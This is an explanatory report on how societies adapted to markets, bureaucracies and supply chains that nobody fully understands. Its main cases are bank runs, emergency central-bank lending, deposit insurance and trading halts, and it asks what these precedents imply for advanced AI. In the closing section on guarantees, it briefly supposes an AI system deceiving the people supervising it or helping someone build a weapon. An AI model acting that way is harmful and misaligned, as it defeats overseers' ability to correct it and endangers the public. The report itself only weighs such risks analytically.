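# Whether Societies Adapted to Powerful Systems They Could Not Understand or Control: The Historical Evidence

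## The question and how the historical record can answer it

People in modern societies depend on financial markets, government offices and long supply chains that none of them fully understands. A worker's wage rises and falls with demand in countries she has never visited, and an official she will never meet decides whether she qualifies for a pension. These systems developed over several centuries and did great damage. Societies found ways to limit it, such as central banks, published accounts, rights of appeal and social insurance.

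Some writers on artificial intelligence use this history to argue that people can learn to live with advanced AI, because they already live with powerful systems they do not understand. The argument works only if societies did adapt to the older systems and advanced AI resembles those systems in whatever made adaptation possible. Even the first condition is less settled than it sounds, because "people adapted" can mean several things, some of which are plainly false for some places and periods.

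### Versions of the claim

The boldest version comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that people are capable of adapting "to almost anything" and cited the change in jobs after the industrial revolution as a precedent. He did not discuss how workers fared or how long they took to adjust, and the value of the precedent depends on both.

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, had already made a more careful case in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022). He groups the three together because each reduces the world to a few narrow inputs (a price, a ticked box on a form, a string of bits) and finds patterns in them without understanding causes. People once attacked markets and bureaucracies as artificial and dehumanising, much as they now attack AI. Danzig cites the economic historian Robert Heilbroner,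 who described the market system as born in an "agony" that began in the thirteenth century and lasted well into the nineteenth. People still argue about markets and bureaucracies, but hardly anyone calls them unnatural. Danzig expects people to eventually stop seeing machine intelligence as unnatural too. But he expects the coming years to be more disorienting than the arrival of markets and bureaucracies was, because the means of controlling those two developed alongside them over centuries. *The Third Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a later restatement of his argument, repeats this warning about time.

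When people stop objecting to something, that is weak evidence that it became harmless. They may stop because a remedy worked, because they gave up, or because they died and their grandchildren never knew anything else. On Heilbroner's dates, the transition took some six hundred years, more than twenty generations, so nobody who suffered at its start lived to get used to the result.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, class large models with print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy, as technologies that let people use information other people have gathered. Large models are the statistical models that power chatbots, trained on enormous collections of human text and images. The paper sets aside future systems that might act as agents in their own right, so its comparison covers less than the phrase "advanced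 AI" suggests. The authors don't find the history especially reassuring. Libel law and editors tempered print, and deposit insurance and the US Securities and Exchange Commission tempered markets, but these institutions "did not emerge on their own". People fought for them over long periods, and the institutions worked unevenly and needed constant revision.

In *The Handover*, the Cambridge political theorist David Runciman (2023) treats the state and the corporation as precedents for AI. He describes both as artificial agents with superhuman powers, which people built for their own convenience and then came to depend on. He uses the term "First Singularity" for the transformation that followed, borrowing the futurists' word for a moment when machines change what human life is. Economies that had barely grown for millennia began to grow rapidly, and life expectancy more than doubled, but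 the same agents also brought global wars, colonial exploitation and environmental ruin. In *Cyborgs Old & New*, a review of the book, Smith emphasizes that Runciman also sees states and corporations as the best available means of restraining AI.

Scholars are more guarded than the slogan, and the economist Brad DeLong is typical. In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, he calls the older institutions "slow-AI", necessary to any complex society and terrifying to the people caught in them, and adds that the new kind is faster.

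### How prices, offices and supply chains work

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the standard account of how prices form without a planner. In its example, tin becomes scarcer, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone. The price rises, and firms that use tin economise on it or switch to a substitute. The substitute then becomes scarcer too, so its users look for substitutes of their own. A few people who know about the gap fill it from elsewhere. Soon tens of thousands of people are using less tin, and hardly any of them know why. Each sees only a small part of the economy, but the parts overlap enough for the information to spread. Hayek compared the producer to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, gives a present-day version, in which a maker of car batteries has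 to know what lithium costs but not how miners extract it.

Hayek, arguing against central planning, counted the price system's lack of a controlling mind as a strength. He also thought that people had stumbled on the system without understanding it. He shows that people can coordinate despite their ignorance, but not that the outcome is good for everyone it affects. Prices reflect what buyers and sellers have reason to count, and Farrell and colleagues point to carbon emissions as a harm that markets may leave out until a state intervenes, for example with a tax.

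Bureaucratic offices make decisions by explicit rules. In *Bureaucracy*, published in 1921 after his death, the German sociologist Max Weber listed the features that set modern officials apart from a ruler's favourites and servants. Each official has a fixed area of responsibility and a place in a hierarchy, where higher offices supervise lower ones. Officials train for the work, do it full time, keep written files, and apply general rules that they have to learn.

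Suppose a widow applies for a pension. The clerk checks her papers against the rule and records the result in a file. He may not let kindness or dislike affect his decision. If she thinks he is wrong, she can appeal to the office above, which can read the same file. In a longer extract reprinted in the anthology section *Theoretical Genealogies*, Weber likens the speed and precision of this apparatus to a machine's advantage over hand production. He writes that officials discharge business "without regard for persons", which he calls the watchword of the market as well. He concedes that the apparatus makes it harder to treat each case on its own merits. The office may be obscure to the widow, who never sees the file and may not know which rule led to her refusal, but someone can use the file to trace the decision. Farrell thinks it is far harder to trace how a large language model produced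 its output.

Supply chains combine contracts between firms with prices. The company that sells the finished product buys from first-tier suppliers, who buy from a second tier, and so on down to the mines. Each firm usually knows its own suppliers but much less about the tiers below them. Even a very large customer has trouble tracing the whole chain. *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, reports that more than 200,000 suppliers help produce what the Pentagon buys. The F-35 fighter has about 40,000 parts that the Pentagon wants to trace. After five years of trying, officials knew the country of origin for first- and second-tier suppliers of 30,000 of them. They estimated that they had this information for under 10 percent of all the suppliers of components and raw materials behind those parts.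 The main federal procurement database listed the United States as the country of origin for 114 of 115 F-35 contracts, but some of the aircraft contained Chinese magnets.

This ignorance is partly a choice. Officials told GAO that they lacked the information mainly because contracts did not require suppliers to provide it, and GAO recommended testing such a requirement. Others in the department doubted that suppliers would agree, or worried about the cost.

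### Opaque, powerful and beyond control

In this report, a system is *opaque* to the people its outputs affect when they cannot trace how it produced those outputs. Opacity depends on the person, so a pension office can be opaque to a widow and fairly clear to a clerk's superior. A system is *powerful* when its outputs determine things people cannot easily do without, such as wages, food, credit or the right to live somewhere, so they cannot realistically walk away.

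People arguing about AI tend to shift between using *beyond control* to mean beyond the control of any individual and using it to mean beyond the control of institutions too. No single buyer sets the price of tin, and no applicant can rewrite the pension rules. But a legislature can change those rules, and a government can cap the price of electricity or appoint a regulator for a stock exchange. Markets, offices and supply chains are beyond any individual's control but partly within the control of institutions. Evidence about them applies to AI only if institutions keep a comparable degree of control over it, which critics of the comparison doubt.

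*Adaptation* means a lasting change in rules, institutions or habits that reduces the harm a system does without anyone having to understand it fully. The *delay* is the number of years between the first widely recorded harm from a system and a remedy that demonstrably works. A society can eventually adapt very well even if the delay is longer than a human life.

### Why opacity troubles some people and not others

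Danzig sorts the people who deal with such systems into four roles. *Users* choose a system as a tool. A driver does not care how an automatic gearbox works, and good designers hide the mechanism on purpose. Danzig argues that familiarity does ease the worry for users.

*Subjects* are the people a system acts on, often without their having chosen it. Markets set their wages, and offices assess their taxes. Danzig rightly observes that subjects are enraged more by the system's crude picture of them than by their inability to see into it. His example is the automated telephone menu, which nobody minds until it has no option for the caller's problem. A person who could listen and make an exception would help the caller much more than an explanation of the menu's software.

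*Partners* share a decision with the system. Danzig's example is an officer whose machine has identified an approaching aircraft as hostile. The officer must weigh that against things the machine does not account for, such as whether there is a war on. Partners need to know when to distrust the output, so they can tolerate little opacity. Societies deal with this largely by training people, and they require more training of pilots than of drivers. Ordinary people facing a complicated market or office hire a partner of their own, typically a lawyer or an accountant.

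*Overseers* design or regulate the system and answer for its failures. Danzig calls opacity "a powerful enemy" for people in this role. Before the 2008 financial crisis, securities built from risky mortgages carried the top credit rating, AAA. Their complexity misled investors, and the markets that traded them were relatively lightly regulated. Overseers cannot rely on testing a system once, because it changes after the test. Danzig would have them treat intelligent machines somewhat as organisations treat junior staff, reviewing them continuously and widening or withdrawing their authority accordingly.

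The difference between users and overseers matters for the argument about AI because most of the comforting evidence comes from users. Millions of people trade shares or buy phones without thinking about what lies behind them, but their behavior is little evidence of whether overseers can catch a dangerous fault in time. Users may well be at ease because overseers are distrustful.

### Survival, harm and correction

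The claim that a society adapted may mean that it survived, that the harm fell, or that people kept the ability to correct the system. A society can meet one of these tests and fail another.

Survival is the easiest test of adaptation to pass. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which extends the work of Farrell and colleagues, describes how provincial statistics in Maoist China exaggerated the harvests. The central authorities took grain based on those figures, and over 30 million people starved. The state survived and the party that ran it still governs, so this case counts as adaptation if survival is the test.

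Assessing harm requires asking who was harmed. The same essay describes the grain trade of nineteenth-century Chicago, where standard grades let buyers purchase wheat without inspecting it. Trade grew, and honest dealers gained from knowing what they were buying. But the owners of the grain elevators could mix just enough good grain into poor grain to raise it to a better grade, profiting at the expense of the farmers who had sold it to them. Farmers believed they were being robbed but had difficulty organising against a scheme that looked technical and whose unfairness was hard to explain. A national total of grain sold would reflect the growth in trade but not the farmers' losses.

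The Chicago farmers had too little of the third thing, correction, which is the ability of people harmed by a system, or someone acting for them, to find the fault and force a change. A society can fail to prevent harm and still be able to correct the system. Oversight of American finance did not prevent the crisis of 2008, but new regulation followed it, as it had followed the crash of 1929. Harm can also decrease while correction disappears, if a system makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced but no one can overrule it. For a while, data on outcomes would show only the improvement. Of the three, correction probably matters most for a technology that keeps changing, because a remedy that fits this year's system may not fit next year's.

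### What can count as evidence

Comparing the years before and after a remedy can mislead us about whether it worked. Danzig writes that demands for regulation have followed public trauma "as day follows night". Reform therefore tends to come straight after the worst year, and the years that follow are usually better whatever anyone does. Suppose that 100 banks fail in a country in an ordinary year and 400 in an occasional terrible one. Parliament acts after a terrible year, and the next year 100 banks fail. Failures have dropped by three quarters, but the law may have had no effect.

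A natural experiment gets round this when history happens to provide one. It is an accident that exposed similar groups to different policies, so that their outcomes can be compared. Imagine two similar towns on either side of an administrative boundary that someone drew long ago for unrelated reasons. In a banking panic the authorities lend to banks in one town and refuse loans in the other. Failures rise from 10 to 40 in the first town and from 10 to 70 in the second. The first town's record on its own makes the loans look useless, since failures quadrupled. With its neighbour as the yardstick, the estimated effect is

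(40 − 10) − (70 − 10) = −30,

or about thirty failures prevented. The estimate assumes that without the loans the two towns would have fared alike, and a historian has to argue for that case by case. The result may also not travel. A remedy could have worked because rulers and owners at the time needed people's labour, taxes or votes, and it might do less where they do not.

Comparisons of this kind do not help with survivorship bias, the error of judging a risk only by the cases that survived it. The societies that wrote the record are mostly those that lasted. Suppose a hundred societies each face ten crises, with a 5 percent chance of ruin in each. About sixty will survive all ten (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6), and each can truthfully report that it has always survived its crises. Survivors would report the same if the chance of ruin had been one in a thousand, so their reports cannot show how large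 the risk was.

Survivorship bias is mild for harms that strike often and locally. Some banks fail while their neighbours survive, famines leave witnesses, and a country that handles a panic badly usually still exists to be compared with one that handled it well. The bias is severe for any harm that would leave nobody to record it. Runciman says that states and corporations have the power to kill everyone, and adds, "It hasn't happened yet." For a danger of that kind, we have only one history to study, and it necessarily contains no failures. The historical record is therefore strongest on repeated, survivable harms where some places had a remedy and comparable places did not. Banking panics are among the best documented of these.

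## Lending in a panic and guaranteeing bank deposits

Most depositors don't know who has borrowed their money or how likely the borrowers are to repay it. Until well into the twentieth century, they could also lose their savings simply because other depositors panicked and withdrew their money. Governments now have two main ways to prevent this, neither of which requires depositors to understand banking. A central bank can act as *lender of last resort*, lending to sound banks when nobody else will, and the state can promise to repay depositors if their bank cannot.

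### Why a sound bank can fail

A *bank run* happens when many depositors withdraw at once because each expects the others to withdraw. The standard explanation comes from *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig 2000), a reprint of a 1983 paper. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) later simplified it into a numerical example.

A hundred people have $1 each. Their only investment pays $1 if they cash it in early and $2 if they wait. A quarter of them will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance who. A bank takes all $100, buys the investment, and promises each depositor either $1.28 early or about $1.81 late. On average the bank pays a little less than the investment would ($1.68 against $1.75), but it pays more to people who need their money early. Anyone sufficiently averse to risk will prefer the bank.

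If only the 25 people who need money early withdraw, the bank cashes in $32 of its investment to pay them $1.28 each. The other $68 doubles to $136, which gives the 75 who waited $1.81 each. A depositor who doesn't need money early gets $1.81 by waiting and $1.28 by withdrawing, so she waits if she expects the other patient depositors to do the same.

Now suppose she expects everybody to withdraw. The bank has promised 100 × $1.28 = $128 but can raise only $100. It can pay 78 people in full, with 16 cents left over. Anyone who waits gets nothing, so she should join the queue, and so should everyone else. Together the depositors get $100 instead of the $168 they would get in the calm case.

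A run does not require everyone to panic at the outset. If *n* people withdraw early, each person who waits gets

2 × (100 − 1.28*n*) / (100 − *n*) dollars.

If 56 people withdraw early, a depositor who waits receives $1.29, slightly more than she would get by withdrawing. If 57 do, she receives $1.26, less than she would get by withdrawing. A patient depositor should therefore withdraw early if she expects 57 or more people to do so.

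The bank's investments are the same whether or not there is a run. A depositor could inspect every loan, find them all sound, and still be right to run. Diamond points out that a newspaper story can start a run even if many readers know it is false, because they expect other people to act on it. Better information about the bank would therefore not be enough to protect its depositors, who also need a reason to stop worrying that others will run.

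### How a loan or a guarantee removes the reason to run

A loan can do this. If all 100 depositors demand their $1.28, the bank cashes in $32 of its investment as before and borrows the other $96 from the central bank. The remaining $68 grows to $136, so the bank can repay the loan with up to $40 in interest. The central bank makes a profit, and depositors who know that it will lend have no reason to rush to withdraw.

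A guarantee works more directly. The state promises to honour the bank's terms, $1.28 early or $1.81 late, however many people withdraw. The patient depositor compares two certain sums and waits for the larger one. She doesn't need to know what the bank owns or what her neighbours are thinking. If everybody believes the promise, nobody runs, and the state never has to pay. Diamond says the promise should come from a government because a private insurer could itself fail in a run unless it held a large stock of cash, whereas a government can raise the money through taxes. He also prefers a guarantee written into law to lending at a central bank's discretion, since depositors who doubt that the central bank will lend may run anyway.

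All this assumes the bank is sound. If the investment pays only $1 late instead of $2, the 75 people who wait must share $68, or 91 cents each, and it makes sense to run whatever the others do. A central bank that lent $96 would get back at most $68. A government that had guaranteed $1.81 to each of the 75 would owe $136 and recover $68, so taxpayers would lose the other $68. Depositors no longer need to understand the bank, but someone else has to be able to tell whether it is solvent.

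The model also has critics among historians of banking. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the model is based more on myths about American banks than on their history. It cites evidence that the run of 1933 was largely a run on the dollar. People expected President Roosevelt to devalue the currency, so they withdrew money from banks they thought were sound in order to get gold. A guarantee of deposits in dollars would not have calmed that fear.

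### Britain learns to lend, 1802–1873

Henry Thornton, a London banker and member of Parliament, worked out most of the case for emergency lending in an 1802 book on paper credit. He wanted the Bank of England, then a private company with special privileges, to lend more in a panic. He also warned that rescuing every reckless country bank would encourage recklessness. Economists now call this problem *moral hazard*, meaning that people take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss.

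The Bank's directors were slow to act on such advice, and Walter Bagehot listed their failures in *Lombard Street* (1873). In 1825 they let the Bank's gold and silver fall from £10.7 million to £1.3 million in a year, and the panic that followed was still notorious almost fifty years later. More crises came in 1837–39, 1847 and 1857. Part of the difficulty was an Act of 1844 that tied the number of banknotes the Bank could issue to its gold. *Bagehot for Central Bankers* explains that the theory behind the Act left no room for a lender of last resort. Governments had to let the Bank break the limit in 1847, 1857 and 1866.

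In May 1866, Overend Gurney, the largest London firm dealing in merchants' debts, failed. Sowerbutts, Schneebalg and Hubert (2016), in *The demise of Overend Gurney*, reconstruct the episode from the Bank's daily accounts. Overend asked the Bank for help on 9 May. The Bank sent a committee to look at the firm's books, concluded that it was insolvent, and refused. Overend closed the next afternoon, and panic spread through the City. The Bank then lent so heavily to other firms that it used up 85 percent of its cash in three days. The government agreed to suspend the 1844 limit on notes, and confidence returned. The Bank never had to issue the extra notes, much as a government in Diamond's example never has to pay out on its guarantee.

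Bagehot, who edited *The Economist*, drew two rules from episodes like this. In a panic, the Bank should charge a very high interest rate, so that people who don't really need the money stay away and the reserve lasts longer. At that rate, it should lend as much as anyone with good security asks for, because news that it has turned away one sound borrower will alarm all the others. He also wanted the Bank to announce the policy in advance. Thomson Hankey, one of the Bank's most experienced directors, called the idea that bankers could count on such help "the most mischievous doctrine ever broached" in the country's banking world.

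Counting from 1825 to 1866, the delay in Britain was 41 years. That is probably a minimum, since historians disagree about when the Bank took on the role. Schneider's *The Politics of Last Resort Lending and the Overend & Gurney Crisis* finds that the Bank's commercial aims did much to shape its lending in 1866. An article from AIER, an American free-market think tank, notes that commercial banks permanently increased their holdings of cash and similar assets after the crises of 1866, 1878 and 1890, and argues that this is evidence they did not trust the Bank to rescue them. I would not put much weight on this argument, because cautious banks might hold more cash after a crisis even with a reliable lender behind them.

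### A border through Mississippi

Banks across the United States stopped redeeming their notes in the panic of 1837, and further panics followed for the rest of the century. Congress created a central bank, the Federal Reserve, only in 1913. It consisted of twelve regional banks, each largely free to decide how to treat banks in trouble. When the next great wave of runs came in 1930, 57 years after Bagehot's book, most of the twelve did little to help.

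The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta was the exception. The border between its district and the St. Louis district ran through the middle of Mississippi, which created a natural experiment. *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression* (Richardson and Troost 2009) compared the banks on either side, which had the same state laws and examiners and whose customers mostly grew cotton. Atlanta followed Bagehot and rushed cash to banks facing runs. St. Louis believed that credit should shrink in a recession, and when it did lend, it demanded about $2 of a bank's best assets as collateral for every $1 of cash.

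In November 1930 a financial conglomerate called Caldwell and Company collapsed in Tennessee. Banks in neighbouring Mississippi had no ties to it, and the state stayed calm for six weeks. On 19 December state officials closed three banks, and rumours set off runs that spread across the state within a week. Forty-nine banks quickly closed. Most local banks did not belong to the Federal Reserve, so its help reached them through larger city banks, which borrowed from it and lent them the money.

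| | Atlanta side | St. Louis side |
|---|---|---|
| Banks in July 1930 | 127 | 167 |
| Banks in July 1931 | 114 | 136 |
| Share suspending, July 1929 to June 1930 | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Share suspending, July 1930 to June 1931 | 14.2% | 39.5% |
| Share suspending, July 1931 to June 1932 | 14.9% | 11.8% |
| Fall in number of wholesale firms, 1929–33 | 18.1% | 34.7% |
| Fall in wholesale sales, 1929–33 | 57.7% | 65.9% |

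A bank "suspends" when it shuts its doors to depositors for at least a day, whether or not it reopens. Applying the method of the two imaginary towns to the suspension rates gives

(14.2 − 7.1) − (39.5 − 3.0) = −29.4,

or about 29 fewer suspensions for every 100 banks. This may flatter Atlanta slightly, because its rate in the earlier year was high after large employers closed in two southern towns. The plain gap in the panic year, 25 points, is a more cautious estimate. Either way the effect is large.

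Richardson and Troost tested other explanations for the gap. It remained when they compared only banks near the border, and when they compared only banks founded before the Federal Reserve existed, whose owners could not have chosen their side of the border. The gap disappeared after July 1931, when St. Louis began lending more freely. The St. Louis side also seems to have lost banks that deserved to survive, since examiners had rated the assets of 37 of the 67 banks that suspended there during the panic as good.

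Lending and trade fell less on the Atlanta side. The two economists estimate that each dollar of lending lost when the panic destroyed a bank reduced wholesale business by about $4 a year, since a bank could lend the same dollar four times a year on three-month loans. Bank failures outside the panic had no clear effect of this kind. Atlanta's policy cost the public nothing, because borrowers repaid the emergency loans and the Atlanta Fed made a profit.

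*Monetary Intervention Really Did Mitigate Banking Panics During the Great Depression* (Jalil, 2012) extended the test from one state to the whole border of the Atlanta district, comparing 1,461 banks in 356 counties within 50 miles of the line. Atlanta's lending cut suspensions by 32 to 48 percent in some regions in 1929 and 1930. Part of the effect came from letting depositors see the cash. In July 1929 the Atlanta Fed flew $1 million to Tampa, Florida, to stop a run, and newspapers reported that the sight of money stacked in the tellers' cages calmed the crowd. The Atlanta Fed's own reserves held steady through the panics, which suggests that the other regional Reserve Banks could have afforded to do the same.

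From 1931 to 1933, however, Jalil found no effect distinguishable from zero. The convergence of policy in St. Louis explains only part of this, because the other neighbouring districts did not change course. He thinks the more likely reason is that many banks were insolvent by then, and a loan cannot save an insolvent bank. This would also help reconcile his results with earlier work by the economists Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason, who found that the condition of individual banks predicted most failures. The border studies therefore support emergency lending early in a crisis, while most of the banks in trouble are still solvent.

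### Deposit insurance and the fall in bank failures

Congress passed federal deposit insurance in 1933, after a nationwide bank holiday, and it took effect in January 1934. The United States took 97 years to put it in place, counting from the panic of 1837.

More than 9,000 American banks suspended operations between 1930 and 1933, but nine insured banks failed in 1934. Failures of insured banks then stayed below a hundred a year for half a century. In Mississippi, the share of banks suspending operations fell from 28.9 percent in the year to June 1931 to 0.9 percent in the year to June 1934.

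This before-and-after comparison can mislead. Insurance covered only the second half of that last Mississippi year. By then the state had lost nearly a third of its banks, presumably including many of the weakest, and the national economy had begun to recover. Federal insurance also started everywhere on the same day, so there was no neighbouring district without it to compare. Insurance very likely helped, since it removes the reason to run and the calm lasted so long, but nobody can estimate how much of the drop it caused as confidently as they can estimate the effect of lending by comparing banks across the district border in Mississippi.

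### What the remedy costs

Mississippi ran a state deposit insurance scheme from 1914 until March 1930, nine months before the panic. The state's superintendent of banking wanted to end it, arguing that insured depositors stopped watching their banks and managers grew careless.

A small example shows why he might have been right. A bank has $100 of insured deposits to repay. It can make safe loans that return $105, or risky ones that return $130 or $60 with equal chances. The risky loans return less on average ($95), but the bank's owners keep $30 if the loans do well and lose only the bank if they do badly. The owners' expected gain from the risky loans is $15, compared with $5 from the safe ones, and the insurer's expected loss is $20. Without insurance, depositors would demand more interest or take their money elsewhere. Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* makes the same point about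 the Diamond–Dybvig model: once loans can default, insurance that makes depositors willing to wait also lets the bank gamble without fear of a run.

In a 2002 study of 61 countries between 1980 and 1997, the economists Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache reported that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely. The effect was stronger where coverage was generous and where legal and supervisory institutions were weak. The cause is hard to establish, because countries that expect trouble may be more likely to adopt insurance. Still, the pattern fits the theory that insurance encourages banks to take excessive risks, since weak institutions are least able to stop them.

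Withdrawing protection can also be dangerous. In 1858 the Bank of England restricted lending to firms like Overend because it feared that easy access to its loans had made them reckless. Sowerbutts and colleagues suggest that the rule made Overend's ordinary business less profitable, which may have helped push it into the bad loans that ruined it.

When supervision fails, the public pays. Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, count 164 banking crises worldwide from 1970 to 2025, including borderline cases. The median direct cost to governments was 6.7 percent of a year's GDP in high-income countries and 7.5 percent elsewhere. Lost output was usually larger, with a median shortfall from the previous trend over the first four years of about 32 percent of a year's GDP in high-income countries and 11 percent elsewhere. They warn that other shocks account for some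 of these losses. Ireland's 2008 crisis cost its government 37.6 percent of GDP, which taxpayers had to cover even if they had never owned a bank share.

A guarantee can also fail because the state cannot afford it. Laeven and Valencia note that blanket guarantees are less common in poorer countries, possibly because banks there owe more in foreign currency, which the government cannot print. After a crisis began in Lebanon in 2019, officials restricted withdrawals, and the International Monetary Fund later estimated the financial system's losses at more than three times the country's annual output.

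### Rarer crises, or different ones

The run on Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender, showed that ninety years of deposit insurance had not ended bank runs in the United States. About 90 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, nearly a quarter of its deposits, many of them online. Over the next two days, depositors at Signature Bank in New York withdrew about a fifth of that bank's deposits. The authorities then promised to protect all depositors at both banks, including the uninsured, and the Federal Reserve set up a lending facility. A third bank, First Republic, failed in May.

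Laeven and Valencia do not count this as a systemic crisis, because the emergency lending peaked at about 1 percent of American banks' liabilities and the restructuring cost the government nothing. The remedy worked in that the runs did not spread. But officials had to extend the guarantee after the run had started, to depositors the law had not promised to cover. Large depositors may now reasonably expect the same treatment next time, which gives them less reason to choose their banks carefully.

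Runs by small savers on sound banks have become rare in countries with a credible guarantee, but banking crises have not. They came in waves after 1970, hitting Latin America in the early 1980s, the former Soviet countries and Asia in the 1990s, and countries across the rich world in 2008. The two decades after the Second World War were much calmer, but few countries other than the United States had deposit insurance then, so insurance cannot be the main reason. Many governments in those decades tightly controlled what banks could lend and how money crossed borders.

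There are some signs of improvement. Despite a pandemic and a surge in inflation, the database has only two entries that begin after 2019, in Vietnam and Sri Lanka, and both are borderline. Laeven and Valencia credit this partly to post-2008 rules that made banks hold more capital and partly to prompt government support. But the mid-2000s were quiet too, so a few quiet years are weak evidence of lasting improvement.

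Depositors who would once have lost their savings now usually keep them, and some of the harm falls instead on taxpayers and on people who lose work in the recession that follows. This spreads the losses over people better able to bear them, but it also makes it harder to see who those people are.

### What a guarantee could do about AI

A promise of money stops a bank run because depositors withdraw when they expect others to. A few possible harms from AI could arise in the same way. If many people let similar software manage their savings, the programs might all move money out of a bank within minutes of a rumour. Deposit insurance already deals with much of this risk, since moving an insured deposit would gain the saver nothing.

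A second case is a run on an AI supplier. Hospitals and tax offices might depend on one company that has borrowed heavily to build its data centres. If customers expect others to leave, each has reason to leave early, and the company could fail even though its service works and its business is sound. A public lender could keep it going by lending on Bagehot's terms. The lender would also face Thornton's problem, because a company that expects a rescue will borrow more, and its customers will not bother to arrange an alternative.

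Such guarantees would still depend on examiners. The Bank of England's committee could read Overend's books and see that the firm was insolvent. A state that agreed to cover losses caused by an AI system would have to judge how likely the system is to cause them, and its examiners may not be able to do that. The state would then be like an insurer that cannot tell safe loans from risky ones.

Money can at best compensate people for most other harms. A state could repay people who lose their savings to a caller with a cloned voice, but this is closer to accident insurance than to deposit insurance, since promising to pay would not prevent the calls. It could also pay someone wrongly imprisoned because of a faulty system, but only afterwards. Public confidence does not affect whether an AI system deceives the people supervising it or helps someone build a weapon. Reassurance might even make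 things worse by reducing the pressure to fix the system. If the damage were large enough to ruin the state's finances, the state could not honour its guarantee when people needed it.

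## Trading halts, bank closures and separated markets

Paying people afterwards does not stop a harm while it is under way, but authorities can temporarily stop the activity causing it by closing banks or suspending share trading. A *circuit breaker* is a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move by a set amount. A halt gives people time to check what they hold and who owes them money, look for buyers, and share what they know. It does not change what banks own or what companies are worth, so how much it helps depends on how people use the time.

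### The bank holiday of 1933

On 14 February 1933 the governor of Michigan closed his state's banks to stop a run. Michigan firms that could not reach their money drew on accounts elsewhere. Depositors in other states feared that their own governors might do the same and withdrew their money while they could. Governors then closed more banks, as depositors had feared. According to the magazine Financial History (2023), people were holding $7.25 billion in cash by the week ending 8 March, up from about $5.36 billion in January and early February. By 3 March, President Hoover's last day in office, banks in most states had closed or were limiting withdrawals. Hoover would not declare a national closure without the public support of his successor, Franklin Roosevelt, who replied that he had no authority yet.

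The economist William Silber describes what came next in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (2009). On Sunday 5 March Roosevelt suspended all banking for four days, starting on Monday. On Thursday 9 March Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, and Roosevelt extended the closure by three days. That Sunday he explained in a fifteen-minute radio address that the government would reopen sound banks in stages. The first banks reopened on Monday 13 March, and depositors queued to put their money back. Within two weeks they had returned more than half the cash they had hoarded. On 15 March, the first trading day after the closure, share prices made their largest ever one-day percentage gain.

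Silber does not think the week-long closure achieved this. The Act provided for emergency currency, which Roosevelt pressed the Federal Reserve to use in support of the reopened banks. In effect, the government was insuring deposits months before Congress created deposit insurance, and contemporary newspapers understood this. The holiday also stopped banks paying out gold, which would have calmed anyone fleeing the dollar rather than a particular bank. Nobody can separate these effects, because the measures applied to the whole country at the same time.

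Michigan's closure prompted depositors in other states to rush to withdraw their money, while the national closure stopped withdrawals everywhere. But for a week people had to rely on shop credit and on paper money printed by towns and employers. According to the economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, fewer than 12,000 of about 17,800 commercial banks had permission to open by 15 March, and roughly 2,000 never reopened, so some of their depositors lost money.

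### The crash of October 1987

Many large investors in the 1980s used a technique called portfolio insurance. A computer program sold stock index futures (contracts to buy or sell a basket of shares at a later date) as the market fell, and sold more if it fell further. This could protect one investor, but if many used it, each round of selling lowered prices and triggered more selling.

Stock prices fell by about a tenth between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October 1987. Portfolio insurance programs called for at least $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had managed less than $4 billion. Other traders knew roughly how the programs worked, so they expected heavy selling on Monday and tried to sell first. On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones index fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent, to 1,738.74. On Tuesday the Federal Reserve promised to lend freely. Around midday the Chicago futures exchange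 halted trading in index futures for about fifty minutes, and prices rose that afternoon.

In January 1988, a task force that President Reagan had appointed under the banker Nicholas Brady recommended circuit breakers for three reasons. A pause would let firms settle up and find out who was still solvent. It would give investors time to learn that shares were cheap and that sellers could not find enough buyers. And it would correct the false belief, which portfolio insurance relied on, that anyone can sell any amount at any moment. The task force argued that planned halts would be better than the unplanned ones of October, when telephones went unanswered and order systems broke down.

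Exchanges adopted the idea in October 1988, a year after the 1987 crash but 59 years after the 1929 crash. They probably acted so quickly after the 1987 crash in large part because there was a regulator and only a handful of exchanges, which could all agree on one rule.

Hong Kong shows how little a pause can do by itself. Its exchange closed for four days after the October 1987 crash, but the authorities had no equivalent of Roosevelt's Emergency Banking Act to announce before trading resumed. When the exchange reopened on 26 October, the main index fell by a third in a single day.

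### Five seconds in May 2010

By 2010 computers did most of the trading in index futures, and a crash could end before anyone could meet to discuss it. The official account of the May 6 crash is *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by staff of the futures regulator, the CFTC, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Share prices were already down that day because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

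High-frequency traders, firms whose computers hold contracts for seconds or less, bought many of the contracts at first and then began to sell. With few other buyers, they traded contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised trading volume and made the program sell faster. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The price had fallen more than 5 percent in under five minutes.

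The last drop was the steepest. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the CME, the exchange that runs E-mini trading, described a fall of 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts. At 2:45:28, after the price had touched 1,056, an automatic function paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and by 3:08 the price was back at about 1,124.

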